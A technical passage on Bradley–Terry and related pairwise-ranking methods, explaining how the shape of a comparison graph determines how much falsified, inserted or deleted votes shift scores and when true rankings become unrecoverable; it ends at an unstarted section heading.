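# How the structure of a comparison graph affects the damage done by corrupted comparisons

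## Comparison graphs, scores and corrupted comparisons

Pairwise comparison ranks items without asking judges to give them numerical ratings. Each judge picks the better of two items, and a statistical procedure turns these choices into a score for every item. Chess and tennis ratings work this way, as do public leaderboards of chatbots, where each vote compares two models' answers to the same prompt. The reward models that developers use to train chatbots also work this way, but they score individual answers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the statistical model that all these uses share.

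Few of these datasets compare every pair of items. Some pairs have thousands of votes and most have none, and this pattern of comparisons strongly affects how much damage a few false votes can do.

A weighted comparison graph has a dot for every item and a line between every pair that has been compared at least once, labelled with the number of comparisons. For example, if judges have compared chatbot A with B twice, and A with C, B with C and C with D once each, then A, B and C form a triangle, and D is connected only to C.

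D has been compared only with C, so a ranking can place D relative to A and B only through C. Without the single C–D comparison, A, B and C would keep their scores relative to one another, but D's score could rise or fall by ten points without contradicting any comparison. Similarly, if teams in one league never play teams in another, each league can be ranked separately, but the results can't determine how the two rankings line up.

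### From verdicts to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item $i$ a score $u_i$ and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An item with a lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so authors choose a zero point, usually by making the scores sum to zero. Many papers use the strength $w_i = e^{u_i}$ instead, and the formula becomes $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. Three methods of estimating the scores recur in this report.

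Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, which amounts to a logistic regression with one coefficient per item. Fang and colleagues recount Ford's 1957 proof that finite scores exist only if, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In the example, D has been compared only once, so it has either no losses or no wins, and its estimated score diverges to plus or minus infinity. A small penalty on large scores keeps the estimates finite.

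Least squares on the graph, now usually known as HodgeRank, comes from Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. For each pair, compute the log-odds $y_{ij}$, the logarithm of $i$'s wins over $j$ divided by its losses. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is an estimate of $u_i - u_j$. Then choose the scores $s$ that minimize

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} m_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - y_{ij})^2$$

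where $m_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons of the pair. A single vote has infinite log-odds, so read the counts in the example as hundreds of votes for a moment, and say that the log-odds put A ahead of B by 0.5, B ahead of C by 0.5, A ahead of C by 1.5 and C ahead of D by 1. The triangle doesn't add up, because going through B gives A a lead over C of only 1. The fit compromises on leads of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.3, and the A–B figure gives the least ground because twice as many votes stand behind it. The C–D figure goes into the scores untouched, as any other figure would have, since no other comparison bears on D.

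*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) computes the scores from a random walk over the items. At each step, the walk picks a possible opponent of the current item and moves there with a probability proportional to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won; otherwise it stays where it is. It therefore drifts towards winners, and the long-run fraction of time it spends on each item is that item's score. With unlimited honest data, these fractions are exactly proportional to the strengths $w_i$, because the walk then moves from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$. In the paper's simulations with 400 items, the method's errors were about the same as those of maximum likelihood.

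Least squares is the easiest of these to reason about. Its scores are a linear function of the log-odds, so changing one observation by a given amount moves each score by a fixed multiple of that amount, regardless of the other votes.

### Measuring how well the graph holds together

The multiples depend on the graph alone, through a matrix called the Laplacian, $L$. It has each item's number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the count for each pair off it. For the example, with rows and columns in the order A, B, C, D and the counts back to single votes,

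$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 & -1 & 0\\ -2 & 3 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The least-squares scores solve $Ls = b$, where $b_i$ is the sum of item $i$'s log-odds against its opponents, each weighted by the number of comparisons between the two items. The rest of this part describes ways to summarize $L$ as a single number.

Effective resistance does this for a pair of items. Replace every comparison with a one-unit electrical resistor and measure the resistance between the two items. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, write it as $(e_i-e_j)^\top L^\dagger (e_i-e_j)$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $L^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$ (the nearest thing to an inverse that $L$ has). For a graph this small, the rules for series and parallel resistors are enough. A and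 B are connected by two direct resistors and by a detour through C with two resistors in series. The direct resistors have a conductance of 2 and the detour has ½, so the total is 2.5 and the resistance is 0.4. C and D are connected by one resistor and no detour, so the resistance is 1. From A to D it is 1.6. Resistance is low when many short routes connect two items, and infinite when there is no route between them.

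A cut is a division of the items into two groups, together with the comparisons between those groups. The cut that separates D from the other items has one comparison, making it the smallest in the example. The cut that separates A and B from C and D has two, and the cut that separates A from the other items has three.

Algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, and it describes the graph as a whole. (The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged.) Suppose each item is assigned a number, and the numbers sum to zero but are not all zero. Algebraic connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the sum of squared differences across the comparisons to the sum of the squared numbers. Here, assigning 1 to A and B, 0 to C and −2 to D minimizes the ratio. The squared differences across the five comparisons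 sum to 6, as do the squares of the numbers, so the algebraic connectivity is 1. A disconnected graph has an algebraic connectivity of 0.

The normalized spectral gap is also a second-smallest eigenvalue, but of the Laplacian rescaled by degree, which is each item's number of comparisons. In the example it is 2/3. The gap describes a random walk that ignores who won and leaves each item along one of its comparisons, chosen at random. A small gap generally means that the walk stays in one part of the graph for a long time.

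The last two quantities can behave quite differently, even though they sound interchangeable. The table gives every quantity for the example, for a version with only one A–B comparison, and for a version with a hundred times as many votes on every pair.

| | One A–B comparison | Two A–B comparisons (the example) | The example with every count × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance A–B | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
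| Resistance C–D | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Resistance A–D | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.016 |
| Smallest cut | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Normalized spectral gap | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The second A–B comparison adds honest information. It raises no resistance and leaves the algebraic connectivity unchanged, yet the normalized gap falls. A walk at A now moves to C one time in three instead of one time in two, so it spends longer moving between A and B. Han and colleagues prove that extra comparisons can never lower the algebraic connectivity or raise a resistance, but the normalized gap has no such guarantee. The hundredfold increase in votes also leaves the normalized gap unchanged, because the gap depends on the shape of the graph and not on the amount of data.

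The literature uses "spectral gap" for both quantities. Han and colleagues mean the algebraic connectivity, while Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, mean the normalized version. Negahban and colleagues use a third version that also accounts for the most negative eigenvalue of the walk. This third version equals 1/3 on the example. It equals 0 on any graph in which every comparison involves one central item, even though such a graph is connected and its scores can be estimated. Readers therefore need to check which definition a theorem about "the spectral gap" uses before they can interpret it.

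### Random error and corruption

Even with honest judges, the scores will be somewhat wrong, because a better item sometimes loses. The graph also affects the size of this random error. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed least squares with $k$ comparisons for each pair joined by an edge. When $k$ is large, the relative error in the strengths is at most of order $\sqrt{\Omega/k}$, leaving aside logarithms and the spread of the strengths. $\Omega$ is the largest resistance between any two items when each edge is one resistor, so $\Omega/k$ is the largest resistance when each comparison is one resistor. They also proved a lower bound on the error of any method, which uses the average resistance instead of the largest.

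On badly connected graphs, error bounds based on resistance are much smaller than those based on the normalized gap. For two dense clusters joined by a long chain, Hendrickx and colleagues calculate that the earlier bound for Rank Centrality, which uses the normalized gap, grows like $n^{3.5}$ in the number of items $n$, while their own resistance-based bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Both are upper bounds on the error of particular methods, so the difference may be due more to the proofs than to the methods. For maximum likelihood, Han and colleagues bound the error for a given pair using one term that depends on the resistance between the two items and another that shrinks as the algebraic connectivity grows.

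Whatever the graph, random error shrinks toward zero as votes accumulate. The error from corruption also shrinks if the number of false votes stays fixed, but not if it grows in proportion to the total. Suppose that C and D are equally good and an adversary rewrites a tenth of their comparisons as wins for D. D will then win about 55% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.2 in the model's scores. With 100 votes, the random error in that lead is also about 0.2, so the false lead is hard to distinguish from random error. With 10,000 votes, the random error falls to 0.02, but the false lead is still 0.2. If the adversary can produce only ten false votes in total, the false lead among 10,000 votes is about 0.002.

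The damage also depends on what the adversary can do. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversary who can change the outcomes of existing comparisons, insert new ones with any outcome, and delete honest ones, in any combination. This adversary also knows the true scores and all the honest data beforehand. On the example graph, changing the C–D verdict moves D to the other side of C. Inserting a few wins for D over A creates a link that no honest judge supplied. Deleting the C–D comparison disconnects D from the rest of the graph and leaves no false statement in the data. Real attackers tend to have narrower powers. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine), for instance, puts malicious voters among honest ones, so the false comparisons come from particular accounts.

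A fourth power is to make some pairs more likely to be compared, while the judges still vote honestly. This is the only power the adversary has in the paper by Lee and colleagues, and the extra A–B vote in the table was an example of its use. The same imbalance can arise without an adversary. Lee and colleagues give the example of a database whose compilers widen its scope halfway through, so that the original items end up with more comparisons among themselves than the newer items have. From here on, "corrupted comparison" means one that somebody has falsified, inserted or deleted, and the term does not cover honest but uneven sampling.

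### Three questions to ask of any comparison graph

In the least-squares example, the A–C log-odds were 0.5 above the value implied by the route through B, and 0.3 of that excess remained in the fitted lead. Any error in the C–D comparison would have remained in full. The share that remains is called the comparison's leverage. It measures how far the comparison moves the scores, and we can calculate it from the graph before anyone votes.

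An adversary who corrupts enough comparisons can make the true scores unrecoverable by any method, which is worse than shifting the estimates. Agarwal and colleagues study how many corruptions this takes when every pair has unlimited votes, so there is no sampling noise and each honest pair shows its exact win rate. The scores are unrecoverable if a different set of scores explains the data equally well. Agarwal and colleagues count corrupted pairs, not single votes, and each pair may represent thousands of votes, so their numbers need care when compared with vote counts. In the example, corrupting one pair is enough, because everything known about D comes through C.

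A corrupted comparison leaves a visible contradiction only if another route connects the two items. A false A–C result conflicts with the route through B, so the log-odds around the triangle don't sum to zero, but the sum doesn't show whether the direct result or the route through B is wrong. A false C–D result creates no conflict because no other route connects C and D. Even a visible contradiction doesn't prove fraud, since groups of honest judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Jiang and colleagues stress. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce such a cycle.

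## Star, path, complete graph and two joined clusters: how far one false vote moves the scores

The quickest way to find a comparison's leverage is to change its verdict and solve for the scores again. The log-odds of a single vote are infinite, so fitting the votes themselves is easier. For a comparison between $i$ and $j$, let $y=+1$ if $i$ won and $y=-1$ if $j$ won. The fitted scores minimize the sum of $(s_i-s_j-y)^2$ over all $N$ comparisons. If two items are compared ten times and one wins seven, its labels average 0.4, so its score is 0.4 higher than the other's when no other path connects them.

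Setting the derivatives to zero gives $Ls=\sum_c y_c(e_i-e_j)$, where the sum runs over the comparisons and $i$ and $j$ are the two items in comparison $c$. The scores are therefore

$$s = L^\dagger \sum_c y_c\,(e_i-e_j)$$

Now change one label, on a comparison between $i$ and $j$, by an amount $d$. Everything else in the sum stays put, so the lead of any item $k$ over any item $l$ changes by

$$\Delta(s_k-s_l) = d\,(e_k-e_l)^\top L^\dagger (e_i-e_j)$$

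Flipping a verdict changes its label between −1 and +1, so $d=\pm 2$. The right-hand side contains no labels, so a flip has the same effect whether the dataset is full of upsets or perfectly consistent, and anyone who knows which pairs were compared can calculate that effect in advance.

Han and colleagues interpret the entries of $L^\dagger(e_i-e_j)$ as the items' voltages when one unit of current enters the resistor network at $i$ and leaves at $j$. No two items can differ in voltage by more than $i$ and $j$ do, so a false vote between $i$ and $j$ changes no other pair's score gap by more than it changes their own. The formula also gives the same value when the two pairs swap places, so no single vote, anywhere in the graph, can change the gap between $k$ and $l$ by more than $d$ times the resistance between them.

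For the pair's own lead, $k=i$ and $l=j$, so the multiplier is the effective resistance $R_{ij}$, which is the leverage of a single comparison. A pair with $m$ comparisons has a combined leverage of $mR_{ij}$, which applied to the pair's log-odds in the previous section.

### The total leverage is fixed

Add up the leverages of all $N$ comparisons:

$$\sum_c (e_i-e_j)^\top L^\dagger (e_i-e_j) = \operatorname{tr}\Big(L^\dagger \sum_c (e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top\Big) = \operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger L) = n-1$$

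The sum inside the brackets is the Laplacian. Multiplying it by its pseudoinverse gives a matrix that removes any common shift of the scores and leaves the rest unchanged, so its trace is $n-1$. In the four-item example, the combined leverages were 0.8 for A–B, 0.6 for A–C, 0.6 for B–C and 1 for C–D, which add up to $4-1=3$.

The average leverage per comparison is therefore $(n-1)/N$ on every connected graph, so only more comparisons can lower it. The choice of pairs does change the largest leverage and how far the effect of a false vote spreads to items that weren't part of that comparison.

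### Four graphs with ten items

Each of the four graphs has ten items. The first three have 90 comparisons, spread evenly over their edges. In the complete graph, every pair is compared twice. In the star, one central item is compared ten times with each of the other nine. In the path, each item is compared ten times with the next one in line. The fourth graph has two clusters of five items, with an edge between every pair inside a cluster and one edge joining the clusters. It has four comparisons on each of its 21 edges, or 84 in total, which is close enough to 90 to compare it with the others.

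| | Complete graph | Star | Path | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per edge | 2 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Average leverage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Largest leverage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Largest shift of the score vector from one flip | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Largest resistance between two items | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 20 | 10 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
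| Typical length of the honest error | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.11 |

(The shift of the score vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The last row assumes ten equally good items and honest votes, and comes up again below.)

On the complete graph, the star and the path, flipping one vote changes the score difference between the two items compared by exactly 0.2, but the effect on the other items differs. On the complete graph, the item that gains the vote rises by 0.1, the item that loses it falls by 0.1, and the other eight don't change. On the star, a flip in favour of an outer item raises it by 0.18 and lowers each of the other nine by 0.02. On the path, a flip on the middle edge raises five items by 0.1 and lowers the other five by 0.1, because that edge is the only connection between the two halves and each half moves as a block. This changes the score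 difference by 0.2 for 25 pairs of items, compared with nine pairs on the star and one on the complete graph.

The two clusters also move as blocks, but the joining edge has only four votes. Flipping one of them moves the clusters apart by 0.5 and changes every item's score by 0.25. The four joining comparisons have a leverage of 0.25 each, while the 80 comparisons inside the clusters have 0.1 each. This imbalance increases if the clusters grow and the votes remain evenly spread. With two clusters of 50, a comparison on the joining edge has about 25 times the average leverage.

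Flipping a vote inside one cluster can also change the scores in the other. Suppose a flip raises the item at one end of the joining edge and lowers one of its neighbours in the same cluster. The whole opposite cluster rises with that item, because the joining edge is the only link between the clusters. These six items rise by 0.05, the neighbour falls by 0.15 and the other three items in its cluster fall by 0.05 each, so the score vector moves by 0.21. A flip between two items that are not on the joining edge moves it by 0.14, as on the complete graph.

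### Why the star does better than its reputation

Leaving aside logarithms, the resistance-based bound doesn't grow with $n$ for a star, two stars joined at their centres or a well-connected random graph. The older bound for Rank Centrality suggests that a star is fragile, as its dependence on one central item might lead one to expect. In the calculations by Hendrickx and colleagues, the older bound is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$ for a star than for a well-connected random graph, and for the two joined stars the factor is $n^{1.5}$. Unlike the resistance-based bound, it contains the ratio of the largest number of opponents to the smallest, which is $n-1$ for a star.

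The result is better because a star has only $n-1$ edges, so each gets a large share of the votes. In the example, each edge gets ten votes, against two on the complete graph. Any two outer items are also only two steps apart. At equal $N$, the resistance between them is $2(n-1)/N$, twice the $(n-1)/N$ between two items on a complete graph, however many items there are. A false vote on a star also doesn't move a large block of items together, because removing an edge cuts off only one item.

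Among trees (connected graphs without loops), the star is best by two measures, average variance and algebraic connectivity. In a tree with one comparison per edge, the resistance between two items is the number of steps between them. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011), a work on the design of experiments, shows that stars are the only trees that minimize the average variance of the estimated differences. Stars also have the highest algebraic connectivity, which is 1 for a star and at most 5/6 for any other tree with five or more items.

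These results depend on even sampling. If an outer item has only one comparison, that comparison has a leverage of 1, and flipping it moves the item's score by 2 instead of 0.2. The small shift also doesn't help find the false vote, because a star has no loops in which a contradiction could appear.

### Adding and removing votes

Adversaries can insert or delete comparisons as well as flip them, and this changes the Laplacian along with the labels. The effect on the pair's own lead still depends on the resistance $R$ between the two items, but now it also depends on the current lead $g$. Inserting a vote with label $y$ changes the lead by

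$$\frac{R}{1+R}\,(y-g)$$

and deleting one changes it by $-\frac{R}{1-R}(y-g)$, with $R$ in both cases taken from the graph before the change.

Suppose three of the four votes on the joining edge favour the first cluster, giving its item on that edge a lead of 0.5. Flipping one of these three votes removes the lead entirely, inserting an opposing vote cuts it by 0.3, and deleting a favourable vote cuts it by 0.17. Flipping has the largest effect here, although an attacker who can create accounts may find insertion much easier. The deletion formula fails at $R=1$, where the deleted comparison was the only connection between two parts of the graph.

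### Bradley–Terry scores and the number of flips needed

Leaderboards usually fit the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood instead of fitting labels by least squares. The fit chooses scores for which every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A flip gives $i$ one more win and $j$ one fewer, so the scores have to move until the expected wins catch up. If the lead in a pair rises by a small amount $\delta$, the expected wins from each of its comparisons rise by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the fitted chance of a win. The equation for the shift is thus the same as before, with each comparison weighted by $p(1-p)$:

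$$\Delta(u_k-u_l) \approx (e_k-e_l)^\top L_p^\dagger (e_i-e_j)$$

Here $L_p$ is the Laplacian with these weights, $p(1-p)$. There is no factor of 2 because a flip changes a win count by 1, rather than a label by 2. The weight is at most ¼, for an even match, and falls to 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time. If $R^*$ is the resistance between the two compared items in the weighted network, one flip changes the gap between their scores by about $R^*$, and the comparison's leverage is $p(1-p)R^*$. These leverages also add up to $n-1$.

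If all ten items are equally strong, every weight is ¼, so every resistance is four times as large as before. A flip that moved the gap between its two items by 0.2 on the label scale moves it by 0.4 in log-odds. These are nearly the same change, because a small lead in log-odds is about twice the average label it corresponds to.

Dividing the gap between two items by the influence of one flip gives a rough count of the flips needed to close it:

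$$\text{flips needed} \approx \frac{u_k-u_l}{\left|(e_k-e_l)^\top L_p^\dagger (e_i-e_j)\right|}$$

Suppose one outer item on the star has won seven of its ten comparisons with the central item and another has won five. On the label scale, the gap between their scores is 0.4 and each flip against the stronger item narrows it by 0.2, so two flips produce a tie and a third reverses the order. With the Bradley–Terry estimate, the gap is 0.85 and a flip narrows it by 0.48, so closing it takes a similar number of flips, 1.8.

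The rule assumes that there are enough suitable votes to flip, and on a complete graph there may not be. With two votes per pair, an adversary needs at least four flips to turn a gap of 0.6 on the label scale into a tie, whereas the rule gives three at 0.2 each. Flipping the pair's two direct votes removes only 0.4 of the gap. The other 0.2 takes two more flips, because flipping a vote between one of the two items and a third item changes the gap by only 0.1. Spreading comparisons over many pairs therefore has a real benefit that the leverage of a single vote doesn't measure.

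### When the linear estimate fails

The least-squares formula for the effect of a changed label is exact. The Bradley–Terry version is a linear approximation, which becomes inaccurate when a pair has few votes and most of them favor one item. The table shows the effect of flipping one vote in a pair whose score difference depends only on that pair's votes.

| Wins and losses before the flip | Estimated change in log-odds | Actual change if a win becomes a loss | Actual change if a loss becomes a win |
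|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.40 | −0.41 | +0.41 |
| 90–10 | 0.11 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| 9–1 | 1.11 | −0.81 | infinite |

In the bottom row, the adversary can remove the only loss, and then the record no longer meets Ford's condition for finite scores. The second-order term that Hendrickx and colleagues need in their proof shows how the trouble grows. For one flip in a pair with $k$ votes, its size relative to the linear estimate is

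$$\frac{|1-2p|}{2k\,p(1-p)}$$

which is 4% for the 90–10 record and 44% for the 9–1 record. An even match has no second-order error at all.

Large attacks cause a similar problem even where the estimate for a single flip is accurate. As the scores move, so do the values of $p$ and the weights in $L_p$. When an adversary pushes a pair from 50–50 towards 95–5, each flip moves the scores more than the one before. Refitting the model after each batch of flips therefore gives a more precise count than scaling up the first estimate.

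### Honest noise on the same graphs

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the best achievable error depends on which pairs are compared when no votes are false. They measure the expected squared length of the error vector, for the least favourable true scores within a fixed range. With $n$ items and $N$ comparisons spread evenly over the edges, the error on any graph is at least of order $n^2/N$. Complete graphs achieve this, as do stars, complete bipartite graphs (two groups, with each item compared to every item in the other group) and expanders (sparse graphs in which any group of up to half the items has many edges leading out). For paths, cycles and two joined clusters, the error is at least of order $n^3/N$. Their bounds don't determine the order of the error for the two-dimensional grid.

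Shah and colleagues also compared graphs in three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between American cities. Each experiment had 140 workers, randomly assigned to a path, two joined clusters, a complete graph, an expander or a grid. The complete graph gave the best results and the path the worst, which broadly agrees with the theory. With a small budget, they prefer an expander, because a complete graph needs $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons to cover every pair once.

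For least squares, there is an exact connection to the effect of a single false vote. If the noise in each label is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of the error is

$$\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger) = \sigma^2 \sum_c \big\|L^\dagger(e_i-e_j)\big\|^2$$

Each term on the right is the squared distance that the score vector moves when one label changes by 1. In the two-cluster example, the joining edge has 4 of the 84 votes but accounts for 51% of the sum. Shah and colleagues prove that no method can improve on $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)$ by more than a constant factor when judges report a noisy numerical difference, and they conjecture that the same holds for wins and losses.

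Hendrickx and colleagues fix the number of comparisons per edge in their resistance-based bounds, so a complete graph gets far more comparisons in total than a star. Shah and colleagues fix the total, which is the fairer basis for choosing between graphs when the number of comparisons is limited.

Both results describe a graph as a whole. For the maximum likelihood score difference between two particular items, the bound that Han and colleagues published in October 2026 is, up to a constant that depends on the range of the scores,

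$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the algebraic connectivity. It holds for all pairs at once with high probability, provided that $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. The resistance term comes from the straight-line approximation described above, and the connectivity term covers what the approximation leaves out.

The estimated difference between two well-connected items can be less accurate because another part of the graph is weakly connected. In one example, two central items each meet all the others $m$ times but never meet each other. The estimated difference between the two uses every vote in the graph, so its random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nm}$. However, each of the other items has only $2m$ votes, and the curve of the logistic function turns the errors in their scores into a bias in that difference. The bias is $3/(4m)$ when one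 central item wins two-thirds of its comparisons and the other wins one-third. Adding more items doesn't reduce it. With 2,048 items, the bias exceeds the typical random error unless $m$ is above about 200.

In practice, the connectivity term can greatly overstate the error of the linear approximation. Han and colleagues took the network of 124,005 men's professional tennis matches between 1,076 players from 1980 to 2024, treated the fitted scores as the truth and simulated new results. For nine pairs of players that they examined closely, the part of the error that the linear approximation missed was between 1.6% and 10.3% of $\sqrt{R^*}$. The general bound allowed for a miss about as large as the random error. This gives some reassurance about using the linear approximation for a few false results on a real network, but the simulations included no adversary.

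### Why a bound on random error doesn't bound an attack

Honest noise and an attack move the scores through the same influences, but only the noise partly cancels. In the straight-line approximation, Han and colleagues write the error in $u_k-u_l$ as a sum over comparisons. Each term is the comparison's influence on the pair multiplied by its random deviation from the expected result. These deviations are independent and average zero. The sum has variance exactly $R^*_{kl}$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{R^*_{kl}}$. An adversary picks votes that all push $u_k-u_l$ in the same direction, so their effects add up in full.

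On the label scale, each of the 90 votes in the ten-item path has an influence of 0.1 on the lead of one end over the other. If the items are equally good, the standard error of that lead is $0.1\sqrt{90}$, or 0.95. Flipping nine votes changes the lead by 1.8 if all the flips favor the same end, but typically by about 0.6 if their directions are random.

Flipping one direct vote on a pair moves the gap between their scores by about $R^*$. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{R^*}$, so it takes about $1/\sqrt{R^*}$ flips to shift the gap by one standard error. In the tennis network, $\sqrt{R^*}$ ranges from 0.095 to 0.638. This means about eleven reversed matches for the best-connected pair of players and two for the worst-connected pair, assuming that they have played each other that often. With a hundred times as many votes everywhere, the number of flips needed rises only tenfold, because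 the standard error also shrinks. The ranking is then harder to move in absolute terms, but a smaller fraction of false votes is enough to push it outside its error bars.

The worst-case results of Shah and colleagues do not cover corrupted votes. They hold for the least favourable set of true scores, but the votes are still honest draws from the model. The bound of Han and colleagues fails with a probability of at most $1/n^2$, but that probability is also over honest votes. An adversary who can choose the verdicts can produce the datasets that honest voting would almost never produce.

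The two criteria can rank graphs differently. Shah and colleagues' analysis puts a path and two joined clusters in the same class, and the path is slightly worse in the ten-item example, with a typical honest error of 1.28 against 1.11. With 100 items and equal numbers of votes, the path's honest error is about 1.6 times that of the two clusters, but the most damaging single flip moves the scores about 25 times as far on the two clusters as on the path.

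## Few links between two groups: when the true scores can no longer be recovered

Flipping one vote on the only link between two clusters moves the least-squares scores of both, but a more careful method might recognise the false vote and ignore it. Once an adversary has corrupted enough comparisons, no method can recover the true scores. Agarwal and colleagues found the precise threshold for the case where uncorrupted win rates are exact. They count an edge as corrupted if an adversary has inserted it or changed its win rate.

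### Three false win rates among five items

Their example has five items and seven edges. The true strengths are (7, 14, 14, 14, 21)/70, so item 5 is the best and item 1 the worst. An adversary who wants to promote items 1 and 2 doubles their strengths and multiplies the other three by 4/7, which gives the false strengths (14, 28, 8, 8, 12)/70. The adversary then changes the win rates on the three edges between the two groups to match the false strengths.

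| Edge | True chance that the first item wins | Reported chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1–3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1–4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2–4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| 3–4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3–5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4–5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Item 2 now comes first and item 1 second, ahead of item 5. On the log-odds scale, the adversary has added 1.25 to the lead of items 1 and 2 over the other three. The four untouched edges each connect two items in the same group, where the ratios between strengths have not changed, so these edges fit the false strengths as well as the true ones. No loop of comparisons shows a contradiction, because every loop crosses between the groups equally often in each direction and the additions cancel.

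The same method works on any cut of any graph. If the items in a group $S$ have total strength $w_S$, the adversary picks a different total $\alpha$, multiplies the strengths in $S$ by $\alpha/w_S$, and multiplies the rest by $(1-\alpha)/(1-w_S)$. In the example, $w_S$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.6.

The adversary needs to change only two of the three edges. If the 2–4 result stays honest, the true strengths conflict with two edges and the false strengths with only one, so anyone who looks for the explanation with the fewest false edges will choose the false strengths. Item 5 is even easier to misplace, because it has only two edges. The honest results make it 1.5 times as strong as items 3 and 4. Suppose the adversary changes the 4–5 result so that item 5 looks half as strong as item 4. Items 3 and 4 are equally strong, so either the 3–5 or the 4–5 result must be false, but the data don't show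 which.

### A majority across every cut

In general, the true strengths are identifiable if and only if honest edges outnumber corrupted ones across every cut:

$$|E_u(S, V\setminus S)| > |E_a(S, V\setminus S)| \quad \text{for every group } S$$

Here $V$ is the set of all items, $E_u$ contains the honest edges that remain in the data, and $E_a$ contains the corrupted ones.

To see why a majority is enough, suppose that two different sets of strengths, $w$ and $w^*$, both agree with a majority of the edges across every cut. Group the items by the ratio $w_u/w^*_u$. There must be at least two groups, since otherwise $w$ and $w^*$ would be the same strengths on a different scale. Take the cut between one group and all the other items. An edge across this cut can't agree with both $w$ and $w^*$, because its two items would then have the same ratio and belong to the same group. So $w$ and $w^*$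 can't both agree with a majority of the edges across this cut, which contradicts the assumption.

The other direction uses the single-cut attack. The adversary corrupts half the edges across a cut so that they agree with a false set of strengths, while the other half agree with the true strengths. All the edges inside the groups agree with both. The data would be the same if the false strengths were true and the adversary had corrupted the other half, so no algorithm can tell the two situations apart. *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing* (Lerman and Shi, 2019) reports the same limit when recovering angles from pairwise differences. Once its test had as many coordinated false edges as uncorrupted ones, the uncorrupted edges were no longer the largest consistent set.

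This half of the theorem describes the worst case, in which the adversary coordinates the false results. Without coordination, corrupting a majority of the edges across a cut may not be enough. Suppose three of five edges are corrupted and each gives a different false lead. The two uncorrupted edges would still agree with each other, and an analyst who knew that at most three edges were false could identify the true lead.

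Altering an edge does twice as much damage as deleting or inserting one. Suppose that $c$ honest edges cross a cut, and the adversary alters $a$ of them, deletes $d$ and inserts $i$ false ones. This leaves $c-a-d$ honest edges and $a+i$ corrupted ones, so the condition fails when $2a+d+i \ge c$. An analyst doesn't know which edges are corrupted, so can't check the condition directly, but the size of the smallest cut shows how much corruption the graph can withstand. An adversary who only alters edges must alter at least half of the edges in that cut to make the condition fail.

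The theorem is about edges, so the number of votes needs a separate calculation. If every edge in the five-item example has 1,000 votes, moving the 1–3 and 1–4 win rates from 1/3 to 7/11 takes 303 flips per edge, and moving the 2–4 rate from 1/2 to 7/9 takes 278. The whole attack takes 884 flips, or 13% of the 7,000 votes. A smaller false lead would take fewer flips.

Conversely, the condition can fail on every cut of a dataset that still gives nearly correct scores. One false vote among 1,000 on each of the seven edges would hardly change the scores, but it makes every edge corrupted in the theorem's sense, because none of the win rates is exact any more.

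### Why a limit on each item isn't enough

An adversary who corrupts most of an item's edges can put that item anywhere in the ranking. Even a strict limit on the share of corrupted edges at each item doesn't prevent serious damage when few edges connect two dense groups.

In one example, the items form two groups of 50. Judges compare every pair inside each group, and they also compare each item with one partner in the other group. Every item has 50 edges, 49 inside its group and one outside. Only 50 of the graph's 2,500 edges connect the groups, so corrupting 25 of them is enough to make the groups' relative position unrecoverable. That is 1% of all edges and at most 2% of the edges at any item. A stricter limit at each item would allow no corrupted edges at all. Agarwal and colleagues use graphs of this kind to show that no useful limit per item works for all graphs.

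### The one-quarter threshold on random graphs

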